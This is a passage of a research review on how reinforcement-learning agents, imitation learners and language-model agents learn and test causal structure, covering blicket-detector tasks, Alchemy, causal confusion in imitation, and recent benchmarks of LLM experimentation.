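This goes beyond Dasgupta and colleagues' task in one way but is easier in another. The door opens when the agent presses the correct button, and no confounder makes another button look responsible. The agent only needs to remember which of three buttons worked and learn a route to each. Lansdell also acknowledges that the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can divide a scene into objects and learn to manipulate them individually.

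An earlier experiment in the same paper comes closer to causal discovery. The agent had to distinguish a chain of three variables from a fork in which the first variable affects the third after a delay. With suitable settings, the two structures produce the same observations. The agent learned to tell them apart within a few thousand trials if it could intervene or see which variables had been disturbed by something else. When the variables appeared as blurred pixels and the disturbances were invisible, it needed almost 50,000 trials.

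### Agents that failed on new configurations

The most widely cited negative result uses a toy from developmental psychology called a "blicket detector", which lights up when objects called blickets are placed on it. Some detectors need one blicket and others need two. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version with three objects, using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and PPO2. An overhypothesis is a general belief about what kind of causal rule applies, such as that these machines need two blickets. The agents could test any combination of objects before a quiz on which ones were blickets. They gained a point for each object they classified correctly and lost one for each mistake.

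Agents with memory learned the configurations they trained on, but none did well on held-out configurations. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the agents had mostly memorised causal patterns. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) still cites this result as evidence that AI agents lack flexible causal learning.

But Kosoy and colleagues used only three objects, which allowed three configurations for each rule. Their agents trained on two configurations in some tests and four in others, while Dasgupta and colleagues' agents had more than 58,000 graphs to learn from. A network trained on two configurations can earn full reward by memorizing both, so training does little to favor a general method. Kosoy and colleagues caution that there may have been too little variety. Their agents quickly learned to tell one-blicket machines from two-blicket machines,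 even on held-out configurations, although they couldn't identify the blickets. The two studies are therefore compatible, and they suggest that the variety of training tasks matters a great deal.

Some of the failures came from collecting too little evidence. A decision transformer, which learns from recorded episodes, scored 0.16 out of 3 when it trained on random behaviour. Its score rose to 2.37 when the researchers forced 15 steps of exploration before the quiz. But forced exploration made the A2C and PPO2 agents worse, so a lack of evidence can't have been their only problem.

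For comparison, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, let 85 children aged four and five explore a detector on a screen. The children typically made it light up within half a minute, then kept experimenting for several minutes. They tested the machine 9 to 15 times on average, depending on the condition. They made mistakes, but were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one. The small number of tests they needed isn't a fair measure of how efficiently they learn, because years of experience with objects and machines had prepared them for the task, while an agent that starts with random weights has to get all its knowledge from training.

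### Alchemy

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), which shares several authors with the 2019 paper, provides a harder test of the same method. In its game, potions change the size, colour, shape and value of stones. The effects follow a hidden "chemistry", which changes with every episode but always obeys certain rules. For example, the red and green potions always have opposite effects. There are 167,424 possible chemistries. An episode has ten rounds, so an agent can experiment early and use what it learns later.

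A transformer trained by reward on a billion episodes of a simplified version without graphics scored 155.4, barely more than the 145.7 of a program that dips stones in random potions until the stones reach their highest value. An "ideal observer", which is given the general rules and tracks which chemistries remain possible, scored 284.4. The transformer therefore closed only 7% of the gap between random dipping and the ideal observer.

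The agent's actions revealed nearly everything about the chemistry, but it did not use this information. It consumed as many potions in the last round as in the first, whereas the ideal observer needed fewer as it learned. A strategy that ignores the pairing of potions also matched the agent's behaviour better than one that exploits the pairing. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent a description of the current chemistry, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's, so it could evidently act on the causal structure but had not learned to infer it.

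Extra training tasks largely solved this problem in the simplified game. The network was trained to earn reward and also to output the number of stones and potions of each kind and, in some versions, the chemistry. Its score then approached the ideal observer's, even when it received no extra information during the test. The network could therefore make the inference, but reward alone had been too weak a signal for it to learn how.

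Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, got a similar improvement by separating prediction from action. They trained a transformer on a million episodes of random play to predict what would happen next, then used a search program to try out sequences of actions using the transformer's predictions.

| Method | Score on simplified Alchemy |
|---|---|
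| Random dipping | 145.7 |
| Transformer trained by reward alone | 155.4 |
| Learned predictions with search (500 expansions per move) | 161.8 |
| Learned predictions with search (10,000 expansions per move) | 251.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |

With only 100 expansions per move, each adding one more possible action to the search, the score was 79.3, worse than random dipping, so good predictions were not enough without a lot of planning. Because the training actions were random, learning to predict what followed an action also meant learning what that action caused. Pinon and colleagues reached a much higher score with a thousandth of the episodes, though their method uses far more computation on each move.

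### Larger networks and graphs

Later work supports the part of the 2019 result showing that reward can teach an agent to choose useful interventions. In *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer called CAASL to choose interventions on systems of ten variables. It starts with 50 passive observations, then makes ten interventions. After each one, the AVICI network estimates the causal graph, and CAASL earns reward for any improvement in the estimate.

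On new linear systems, CAASL's data led to about 76 correct entries in the table of 100 possible arrows, compared with about 72 for random interventions. CAASL also beat two older methods that calculate which experiment would be most informative. The graphs had about three arrows per variable, or 30 in total, so an empty graph would already get about 70 entries right. CAASL's data improved on that baseline by about 6 entries and random interventions by about 2, out of a possible 30.

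CAASL still beat random choice when the researchers changed the type of graph, the strength of the effects and the noise. Its advantage shrank as the number of variables rose to 30, and in simulations of gene activity with more than ten genes, it did no better than random choice. In an example with three variables, it intervened only once on the variable that affected nothing. This looks more like adapting to results than anything reported in 2019, but it is a single case.

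Dasgupta and colleagues' agents had to learn both to choose interventions and to infer causal structure from the results. CAASL learned only to choose interventions, because AVICI did the causal inference. CAASL's reward also required the true graph of every training system, as does the reward in *CORE* (2024), which trains one network both to intervene and to estimate the graph. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) instead rewards an agent for intervening where it is uncertain about the graph's arrows, but the agent's designers built an explicit causal graph into it. Success with any of these methods would not show that causal inference emerges from training on an ordinary reward.

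*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) is the largest test of meta-reinforcement learning among these works. It describes AdA, a large transformer trained with an ordinary reward in a simulated world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA adapted to new tasks about as fast as trained human players, and its developers describe its exploration as hypothesis-driven. This is good evidence that the method can scale when the training tasks are varied enough. It is less clear what AdA learned about causes, because an agent that can experiment seldom has to tell a cause from a confounded correlation, which Dasgupta and colleagues designed their task to require.

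Two projects train language models on related skills but provide the causal structure. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) rewards language models for correct answers about interventions and counterfactuals in a given causal model. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) tunes a small Qwen model to propose experiments on a known graph.

### Rewarding curiosity

If an ordinary reward is too weak and a graph-based reward requires the answer in advance, one alternative is to reward an agent for learning itself. A simple way is to reward surprise, meaning observations that the agent's model thought unlikely. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, show that the average surprise has two parts:

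average surprise = information gained about the environment + unavoidable noise

Suppose one button turns a light on or off at random, with equal chances every time, and the agent knows this. Each press brings one bit of surprise but no information about how the button works. A second button either always works or never does, and the agent doesn't know which. Pressing it once brings one bit of surprise and one bit of information, and later presses bring neither. An agent rewarded for surprise will therefore end up pressing the random button forever.

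Elmoznino and colleagues instead reward an observation for how much it improves later predictions. A separate sequence model makes these predictions, learning about each new environment from the observations in its input without changing its weights. The reward is computed by comparing the model's predictions with and without the observation, so nobody has to supply the true graph. If the result of an action depends only on the action and the hidden facts about the environment, the reward approaches the true information gain as episodes get longer. In their experiments, the agents learned to explore optimally.

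They proved that, in general environments, no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions can always equal the information gain on average. This is partly because an observation can improve the next prediction by revealing the current situation, without teaching the agent anything about how the environment works. Dasgupta and colleagues' task avoids this problem because each intervention produces a fresh sample from the same causal model. The problem remains in Alchemy, where a potion's effect on a stone depends on what earlier potions have done to it.

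## Whether agents can learn to intervene by watching others

The agents trained by reward could act during training, but language models learn mostly from records of what people did. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observation alone almost never determines what an intervention would do. Yet language models can use tools and debug programs, which requires some ability to predict the effects of actions.

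Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, suggest a solution to this puzzle. The training data don't need to contain the causal structure of a new system if a learner can learn from them how to investigate one. Suppose an expert always begins by setting each variable in turn, then uses the results to reach a goal. Setting the variables is a fixed routine, so it is easy to copy. A learner that repeats it on a new system gets the same kind of experimental results as the expert, and these contain the information it needs to choose well. It may still fail to use them, but the theorem no longer rules out success. They also point out that an experiment's results are still experimental data when a learner only reads about them.

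### Copying an experimenter

Lampinen and colleagues tested the idea with behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's recorded actions without acting itself. Each episode had a new causal graph of five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable once, to 4 or −4, and saw how the others changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best variable to set.

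In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly, though common causes could make the two correlate. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on D or on variables that acted through D. The network had a separate input and output for each variable, so nothing in its design made it treat D like the others. When the network chose its own actions, it still earned nearly the maximum reward.

A simpler strategy might also have earned much of this reward, so the researchers compared the network's choices with those of four simple rules. The value rule repeats the experiment that led to the highest E. The change rule repeats the experiment that changed E most, but reverses its sign if E fell. Two correlational rules fit regression lines to the values seen in the episode and set the variable with the steepest slope. One fits each variable separately, and the other controls for the other variables.

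For example, suppose that E = 1.5 × D + 0.8 × B, except that negative totals shrink to a fifth of their size, as they did in the main experiment. The routine happens to set D to −4 and B to 4. Ignoring noise, setting D to −4 makes E −1.2 (a fifth of −6), and setting B to 4 makes E 3.2. Both the value rule and the change rule therefore choose B = 4. But somebody who had worked out how the system behaves would choose D = 4, which raises E to 6.

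The network's choices matched the optimal policy significantly more often than they matched any of the four rules, on both training and test graphs. No training episode contained the link it had to find and use, so it can't have recalled the answer. It may have combined familiar parts, however, since in training D could affect other variables and other variables could affect E.

Networks that received only passive samples from each graph during the test did much worse than those that could experiment, though better than networks that received no data. Training on a variety of graph structures also helped, as it seems to for agents trained by reward. The main training set covered 1,277 structures. With 428, the network still generalised to some extent, but with 195 it generalised poorly and showed signs of overfitting.

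Another version had ten variables, but only five mattered in each episode. A cue identified these five, and the expert experimented only on them. On sets of five it had never seen, the network quickly learned to test each relevant variable once and leave the others alone. Lampinen and colleagues call this adaptive experimentation, but the network adapted only to the cue. The expert never changed its plan after a surprising result, so the network had no examples of this to learn from.

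### What explanations add

In the odd-one-out tasks, the agent receives only pixels as input. Objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent is rewarded for picking up an object that is unique in one particular dimension of these three, but it is not told which. In the first three trials, it has a magic wand that changes one feature of an object. In the final trial, it has no wand and must choose among objects that are each unique in a different dimension.

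During training, the network also had to predict sentences explaining the results, for example that an object earned the reward because its shape was unique. It then did well with new combinations of features and with a harder arrangement of the objects. Networks trained without explanations did significantly worse.

Explanations also helped when the training data were completely confounded. In one version, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the actions and rewards couldn't show which dimension mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained different networks to predict explanations about different dimensions. When a later test separated the dimensions, each network nearly always chose by the dimension its explanations had been about.

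The explanations gave these networks the causal information missing from the confounded data, much as causal statements in text do for a language model. The same actions and rewards led to different choices depending on the explanations, so false explanations would presumably have influenced the networks' choices just as much.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022 trained only to predict text. It read four example games in which only two of the three dimensions mattered, then played a game in which the third mattered. It succeeded on the new dimension if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and most reliably if they included both. When the researchers added a fourth object to the final choice, the model still scored far above the 25% expected from guessing.

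This success depended on careful prompting. The researchers chose the best of ten sets of examples by testing each on 20 games about the two familiar dimensions. The expert in the examples also always tested colour, shape and texture in that order. When the expert instead stopped after finding the answer, Chinchilla did much worse with texture as the new dimension. Those examples never showed the expert testing texture or continuing after two failures. So Chinchilla could follow a demonstrated procedure and apply the results to a new case, but the test is weak evidence that it could design an experiment.

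### When more information makes an imitator worse

Imitation can also teach a network the wrong causes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so a network that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, which reverses cause and effect.

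Suppose a recording has 100 frames, and the driver brakes for 20 in a row because of a pedestrian. In each frame, the brake light shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. A network that copies the light is wrong in only two frames, when the braking starts and when it ends, so it is right 98% of the time. But when the network drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

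De Haan and colleagues produced this problem in five control tasks and video games by showing the network the expert's previous action. In Pong, the extra information made the network better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing. They also cite earlier results from simulated driving in *Grand Theft Auto V*:

| | With the car's past path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
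| Prediction error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision figures have wide margins of error, but the overall pattern matches Pong. A better score on recordings can go with worse driving.

To fix this, the researchers trained a single network that could use or ignore each input, let it act with different inputs switched off, and kept the combination that earned the most reward. On two control tasks, this identified the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of episodes. But the method needs each input to correspond to a separate variable. When the researchers mixed the inputs together on one task, the score after 30 episodes fell from −137 to −145.

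Hiding the past from the network is not a general solution either, because some tasks require information about the past. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a simulated robot's previous action predicted its next one. With an older type of network, this predictability was higher than in the expert's demonstrations, as we would expect if the network were copying its previous actions. With diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, it was 10 to 100 times lower. Training diffusion policies to predict past actions as well as future ones brought it close to the expert's level and improved performance.

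Causal confusion therefore takes different forms in different networks. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls it "a standing hazard" of imitation learning. According to its review, each form has so far needed its own fix, except when an expert was available to correct the network as it acted.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that would remain even if a network learned perfectly from unlimited recordings. In its simplest example, an expert knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that one. A network trained only on recordings of this expert learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize. If the network then picks a box at random, it predicts that it will certainly win, although its real chance is one half.

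Experience can make this mistake worse. Another example from the same paper is a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A network that imitates the expert doesn't know which arm is best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

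This should make arm 3 look worse. But in the recordings, a pull of arm 3 was itself evidence, because the expert pulls an arm six times as often if it is the best one. The failure multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any one of the other arms, by the following amounts:

- If the network treats its own pull as an observation: (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 2
- If it treats the pull as an intervention: 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3

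So when the network mistakes its own choice for the expert's, every failure makes it more confident:

| Failures in a row on arm 3 | Probability that arm 3 is best (observation) | Probability that arm 3 is best (intervention) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Ortega and colleagues show six simulated runs of 20 pulls each. In three runs, the model treated its pulls as observations, and it settled on a wrong arm in two of them. In one of those two, it chose arm 3 on 19 of the 20 pulls and won only five times. In the other three runs, the model treated its pulls as interventions. It tried more arms and settled on the best one in all three.

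They suggest that language models can delude themselves in the same way, because a model's own earlier words become part of the text it continues. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found some evidence of a related problem: language models make more mistakes when their input contains their own earlier mistakes. Showing them less of their history helped, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. According to the summary of these results in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were just as susceptible, but the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

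Self-delusion is a plausible explanation. In human writing, earlier mistakes are a sign of a careless author, who will probably make more. A model that treats its own mistakes as the same sign would go on to make more. But a model might also just copy patterns from its input, and these experiments don't distinguish the two explanations.

### Which conditions decide the outcome

Whether an imitator deludes itself depends on what the expert knew. A network that treats its own action as an observation updates its beliefs about a hidden cause like this:

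P(cause | action, result) ∝ P(cause) × P(action | cause) × P(result | cause, action)

Treating the action as an intervention removes the middle factor, P(action | cause). If the expert doesn't know the cause, this factor is the same for every possible cause, so removing it makes no difference. Lampinen and colleagues' expert experimented in an order that didn't depend on the graph, so copying it didn't train a network to treat its own choice of experiments as evidence about the graph. The factor also makes no difference when the expert later acts on its results, if the imitator sees the same results. *RAIL* (2026) gives a similar condition for imitating a teacher without losing performance: the teacher's actions must not depend on anything the student can't see.

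The braking example shows that this isn't enough, because both the driver and the network can see the pedestrian. The pedestrian and the light nearly always appear together in the recordings, which makes it hard to learn which one matters. More recordings can help, and they did in some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks. They can't help in the slot-machine example, because the expert's knowledge is missing from all of them. Ortega and colleagues solve this by letting the network act during training and having the expert say what they would have done at each step. This requires the expert to be present, and doing it from recordings alone was still an open problem in 2021.

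Another option is to take the hidden knowledge away from the expert. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who played maze games or steered a robot to insert pegs into holes. The maze players saw only their immediate surroundings, and the robot's operators couldn't see the shape of the hole. Both groups explored more than fully informed experts, and networks that learned from them did significantly better on new mazes and shapes, even though nothing was hidden in the recordings. The paper also proves that one term in an upper bound on the network's error grows with √(I/m), where I is the expert's information about the task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated, so halving I reduces that term as much as doubling m.

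Language models also seem to learn more from an expert who doesn't know the answer. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to recommend one of three flights to a simulated user over five rounds. Some models copied an "oracle" that always knew the user's choice. Others copied a program that started out ignorant and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so it was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds, where guessing would score 33% and the program itself scored 81%:

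| | Before training | Copied the oracle | Copied the uncertain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A model can match the oracle's first recommendation only by luck, because nothing in the conversation has revealed the user's preferences yet. But it can learn to copy the program's reasonable guesses. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the Gemma models internally and found that the one taught by the oracle encoded more about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations. Neither study tests whether a model can learn to experiment, because the user reveals the preferred flight whatever the model recommends.

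Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, tested models that had to choose their own questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy a program that always asks the question expected to be most informative. In one task, the model asked a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommended one of 40 other films. Trained on only the program's questions and recommendations, it recommended the user's favourite 8.5% of the time. Training it to also write out the program's estimates of the user's tastes before each action raised this to 34.5%, close to the program's 41%.

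The first model's questions were already fairly good. When the researchers applied ideal inference to its conversations, they recovered much of the program's success, so the model had learned to gather evidence better than to draw conclusions from it. The written estimates helped it draw conclusions, much as explanations did in the odd-one-out tasks. They made almost no difference in a task about hidden circuits (92.0% without them and 92.7% with them), where the answers to the model's questions already gave most of the solution.

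However, when Li and colleagues trained models on two of their three tasks and tested them on the third, the models did no better than the untrained model. Lampinen and colleagues tested their networks only on new versions of the training tasks. Both results show that imitation can teach a procedure for investigating one kind of system, which is much narrower than a general ability to experiment.

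## How well language-model agents run their own experiments

Imitation can teach a network to investigate one kind of system, but users of commercial language models may ask an agent to investigate a system it has never seen. The agent then has to choose its own experiments and decide when it has enough evidence. Since 2025, several teams have tested how well agents do this, using invented systems so that no model could recall the answer.

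### Rules that need two objects

One popular test uses the blicket detector, the toy machine on which small agents trained by reward did badly in 2022. One blicket is enough to light up the machine under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all the blickets to be on it. The agent has to find out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

Suppose you know that exactly two of four objects (A, B, C and D) are blickets. Six pairs and two rules (OR and AND) give 12 possibilities. If the machine lights up with only A on it, the rule must be OR and A must be a blicket, which leaves three possibilities. If it stays dark, nine remain. Under an AND rule, the machine stays dark for any object on its own, so testing objects one at a time is slow. Even when A and B together light it up, you can't yet tell whether one of them would have been enough.

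This makes AND rules harder for someone who starts with an empty machine and adds objects. But if you start with all four objects on the machine and the light goes out when you remove A, the rule must be AND, and A must be a blicket. That again leaves three possibilities. Consistent with this, *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program that always made the most informative move needed about as many moves for AND rules as for OR rules.

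The language models in that study, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, generally did worse on AND rules, especially with eight objects instead of four. Some explored less efficiently than random choice. To test inference separately, the researchers gave every model the same records of earlier tests. On AND rules, the models did better with the ideal program's records than with GPT-4o's, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. So most had trouble both gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it.

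Most of the models also tended to interpret ambiguous evidence about new objects as if the machine followed an OR rule, even after examples suggesting that it followed an AND rule. Adults showed the same bias in earlier experiments, but four-year-olds did not. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models pick up this bias from text written by adults, though they did not test this.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 306 adults. Two of the four objects in the task were blickets. A third of the adults chose their own tests, with 51 adults for each rule. Each model had 24 trials per rule. A trial counted as a success only if the answer named both the right objects and the right rule.

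| | Successes, OR rule | Successes, AND rule | Average tests in successful AND trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek's reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |
| Adults who chose their tests | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |

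GPT-5 succeeded 92% of the time on the AND rule, compared with 67% for the average adult, and needed slightly fewer tests. The six best adults needed only 8.5 tests, but the researchers picked them for their performance, so comparing them with GPT-5's average is a little unfair. o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoner also ran few tests, but both usually got the answer wrong, so their low counts don't indicate skill.

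Some of the other adults, who could not run their own tests, watched another participant's tests and results. Under the AND rule, these observers identified the right objects 45% of the time, compared with 69% for those who chose the tests. Both groups saw the same evidence, so choosing the tests seems to help people interpret the results.

Good models now solve simple blicket puzzles easily. Alderete and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard AND and OR puzzle they gave it when the prompt described both kinds of rule.

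### Helping agents revise their hypotheses

GX-Chen and colleagues built a scaffold, a program that structures a language model's work. It prompts the model for many different hypotheses, treats them as equally likely, and prompts the model to choose tests that eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, the models did as well on AND rules as on OR rules. The models could therefore represent AND rules, but gave them too little weight without the scaffold.

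Alderete and colleagues tested agents on a harder task, a machine whose rule changes without warning. The machine first needs A and B, but after several successes it needs C, D and E instead. An agent must notice that a rule it has confirmed no longer works, then search for a new one.

Their scaffold has two parts. A plan has the agent test single objects, test combinations, evaluate hypotheses and verify the answer. A monitor, run by the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, checks for signs such as a reliable rule that has stopped working, and alerts the agent. Among trials in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept testing after the change, it found the new rule in 73% without the scaffold, 94% with the plan and 95% with both parts. The monitor mainly stopped the agent from answering too soon. With the plan alone, the agent submitted an answer right at the change, before it could see any contrary evidence,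 in 28% of all trials. Adding the monitor reduced this to 6%.

The designers anticipated this change in the monitor's instructions, so the agent did not have to come up with the idea that rules can change. The scaffold did not reliably help when the machine worked only 70% of the time or when the order of the objects mattered, even though the designers had written instructions for both cases.

### Predicting without the right graph

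A blicket detector has a single effect and a few possible causes. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more complex system, an imaginary laboratory of crystals with properties such as temperature and radiation. A hidden structural causal model with three to seven variables determines these properties and each crystal's resonance frequency. The agent receives some earlier measurements and runs experiments on one crystal. It must then predict the frequency of another crystal that follows the same equations, and write down the causal graph and the equation for frequency.

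They score the prediction and the graph separately. For the graph, they again use F1, the combination of precision (the share of the agent's arrows that are right) and recall (the share of the true arrows that the agent found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the true graph has six arrows and the agent draws eight, of which four are right, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57.

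On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 at its "high" reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases from observation alone, but its graphs had an F1 of 0.47. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 rose to 0.80. Yang and colleagues conclude that a correct prediction does not show that an agent has found the mechanism.

This is right, but the two scores also measure different things. Suppose radiation affects temperature, and frequency equals 5 + 2 × temperature. An agent that finds this equation can predict the second crystal's frequency from its temperature without knowing whether radiation heats the crystal or heat makes it radiate. If the agent misses the arrow from radiation to temperature, its F1 score falls, because F1 covers every arrow. The missing arrow would affect its predictions only if someone asked how changing the radiation would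 affect the frequency.

CausaLab's interventions are also weaker than do(X = x), because they shift a variable without cutting the arrows into it. Suppose temperature equals 10 + 3 × radiation, and radiation is 4. An agent that requests a temperature of 20 replaces only the 10, so the temperature becomes 32. The shift can still reveal an arrow's direction, since it changes only the variables downstream. But the scores don't measure how well the same agents would use interventions that cut the arrows into a variable.

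In the four- and five-variable tests, agents used only about half of the interventions they were allowed, in both successful and failed runs, so stopping early can't by itself explain the failures. The clearer difference is that agents in failed runs usually submitted hypotheses that contradicted their own data. Adding a step in which the agent checks its hypothesis against those data raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. That is only six more systems out of 50, so the true benefit could be quite different.

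Agents can also repair a system without correctly identifying what was wrong with it. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, built artificial networks of 20 genes and introduced a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty to health, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of the faults and Sonnet 35%. An agent can often block the effects of a faulty gene further downstream without knowing which gene is faulty.

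### Language models and a classical algorithm

A comparison with ordinary statistical methods helps to show how hard such tasks are. In the Active Causal Discovery Benchmark from September 2026, Deb and colleagues compared two language models with the PC algorithm, which they extended with a simple rule for choosing interventions. Here, interventions do cut the arrows into a variable. The scores for the final graphs, counting an arrow as right only if its direction is right, were:

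| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| Random graphs | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |

The language models' causal arrows were correct about as often as those in random graphs. The PC algorithm drew fewer arrows, but most of them were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.1% when it could only observe, and experimenting did not improve its score.

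Deb and colleagues call the results "a benchmark audit and calibration report" and warn against overinterpreting them. They tested only eight systems at each of six difficulty levels. The graphs were so dense that random guessing scored well; on sparser graphs it would have scored 16.9%. PC also had an advantage because the systems satisfied all its assumptions. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than PC on the two levels with the least data, where PC's statistical tests are unreliable.

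The models had to work from tables of raw numbers, but weak arithmetic may not explain their low scores. When Deb and colleagues provided tools for calculating correlations and testing independence, both models did slightly worse. They spent more time on tests, intervened less and submitted fewer arrows.

### Inference, calculation or search

An agent that gives a wrong answer may have collected poor evidence, failed to do the necessary calculations or drawn the wrong conclusion from good evidence. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures. Their agents must find the direct causes of an outcome using a fixed budget for observations and experiments.

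An agent has to change one variable while holding the others fixed to tell a direct cause from an indirect one. For example, exercise is an indirect cause of health if it affects health only through fitness. Liu and colleagues call this kind of test a controlled experiment.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right direct causes in 14 of 15 systems when given the results of controlled experiments, and in 9 when the experiments had left the other variables free to change. In another test, it was given the causal graph and asked only for the size of each effect. It ran no controlled experiments in any of its 15 attempts.

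Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the errors in systems with linear equations to how agents designed their experiments. This figure overstates the role of design for two reasons. First, the researchers assign each error to the earliest step that failed, so an agent that never tests a variable can't also count as misinterpreting the result. Second, in 80% of the episodes where agents had kept observational data, they could have identified the direct causes by analyzing those data statistically, without a better experiment, but they did not do so.

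Gogleva and colleagues also found evidence that agents have trouble analyzing their results. In 91% of the sessions where experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, agents ran at least one that did, but they diagnosed only 30% of the faults in those sessions. Agents chose such experiments only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random. Gogleva and colleagues compare this to the confirmation bias that *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports in language models.

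To find out why the evidence didn't help, the researchers gave seven models the records of earlier sessions, nearly all from Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt named two possible faults and gave the result each would produce in every experiment, the models chose the correct fault 88% to 100% of the time. Without those predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could match results to predictions but had trouble working out what a fault would cause.

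That step requires a causal model, but it also requires a lot of calculation. The agent has to estimate how 20 genes influence one another and then trace a fault through the network, and the models had to do this in a short answer. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that doesn't understand the causal structure from one that can't do the calculations.

Basic statistical tools helped much more in Liu and colleagues' tests than in Deb and colleagues'. In Liu and colleagues' tests, agents with these tools and the smallest budget did better than agents without tools and with 125 times the budget. This is likely because observations used little of the budget and no variable was hidden, so a good statistical analysis could replace many experiments. In Deb and colleagues' tests, agents started with at most 50 rows of data, and observation alone often could not determine the direction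 of arrows.

Three models that had never run controlled experiments unprompted did so when given a written five-step procedure. They found the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without instructions and got all 15 systems right. Liu and colleagues conclude that a procedure can supply the behaviour but not the capability. Two other models also ran controlled experiments unprompted but scored only 60% and 53%, so running such experiments doesn't by itself explain GPT-6 Astra's success.

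### The newest models on harder systems

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score came from a task where agents could measure every variable. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) sets a harder task with hidden causes. An agent must repair a failing system, such as a greenhouse or data centre, that has about 25 controls. It can run only 15 experiments, but it can use Python code to analyse the data. The controls have realistic names but random causal roles, so general knowledge is an unreliable guide. To succeed, the agent must recover at least 90% of the best possible improvement and largely explain the cause.

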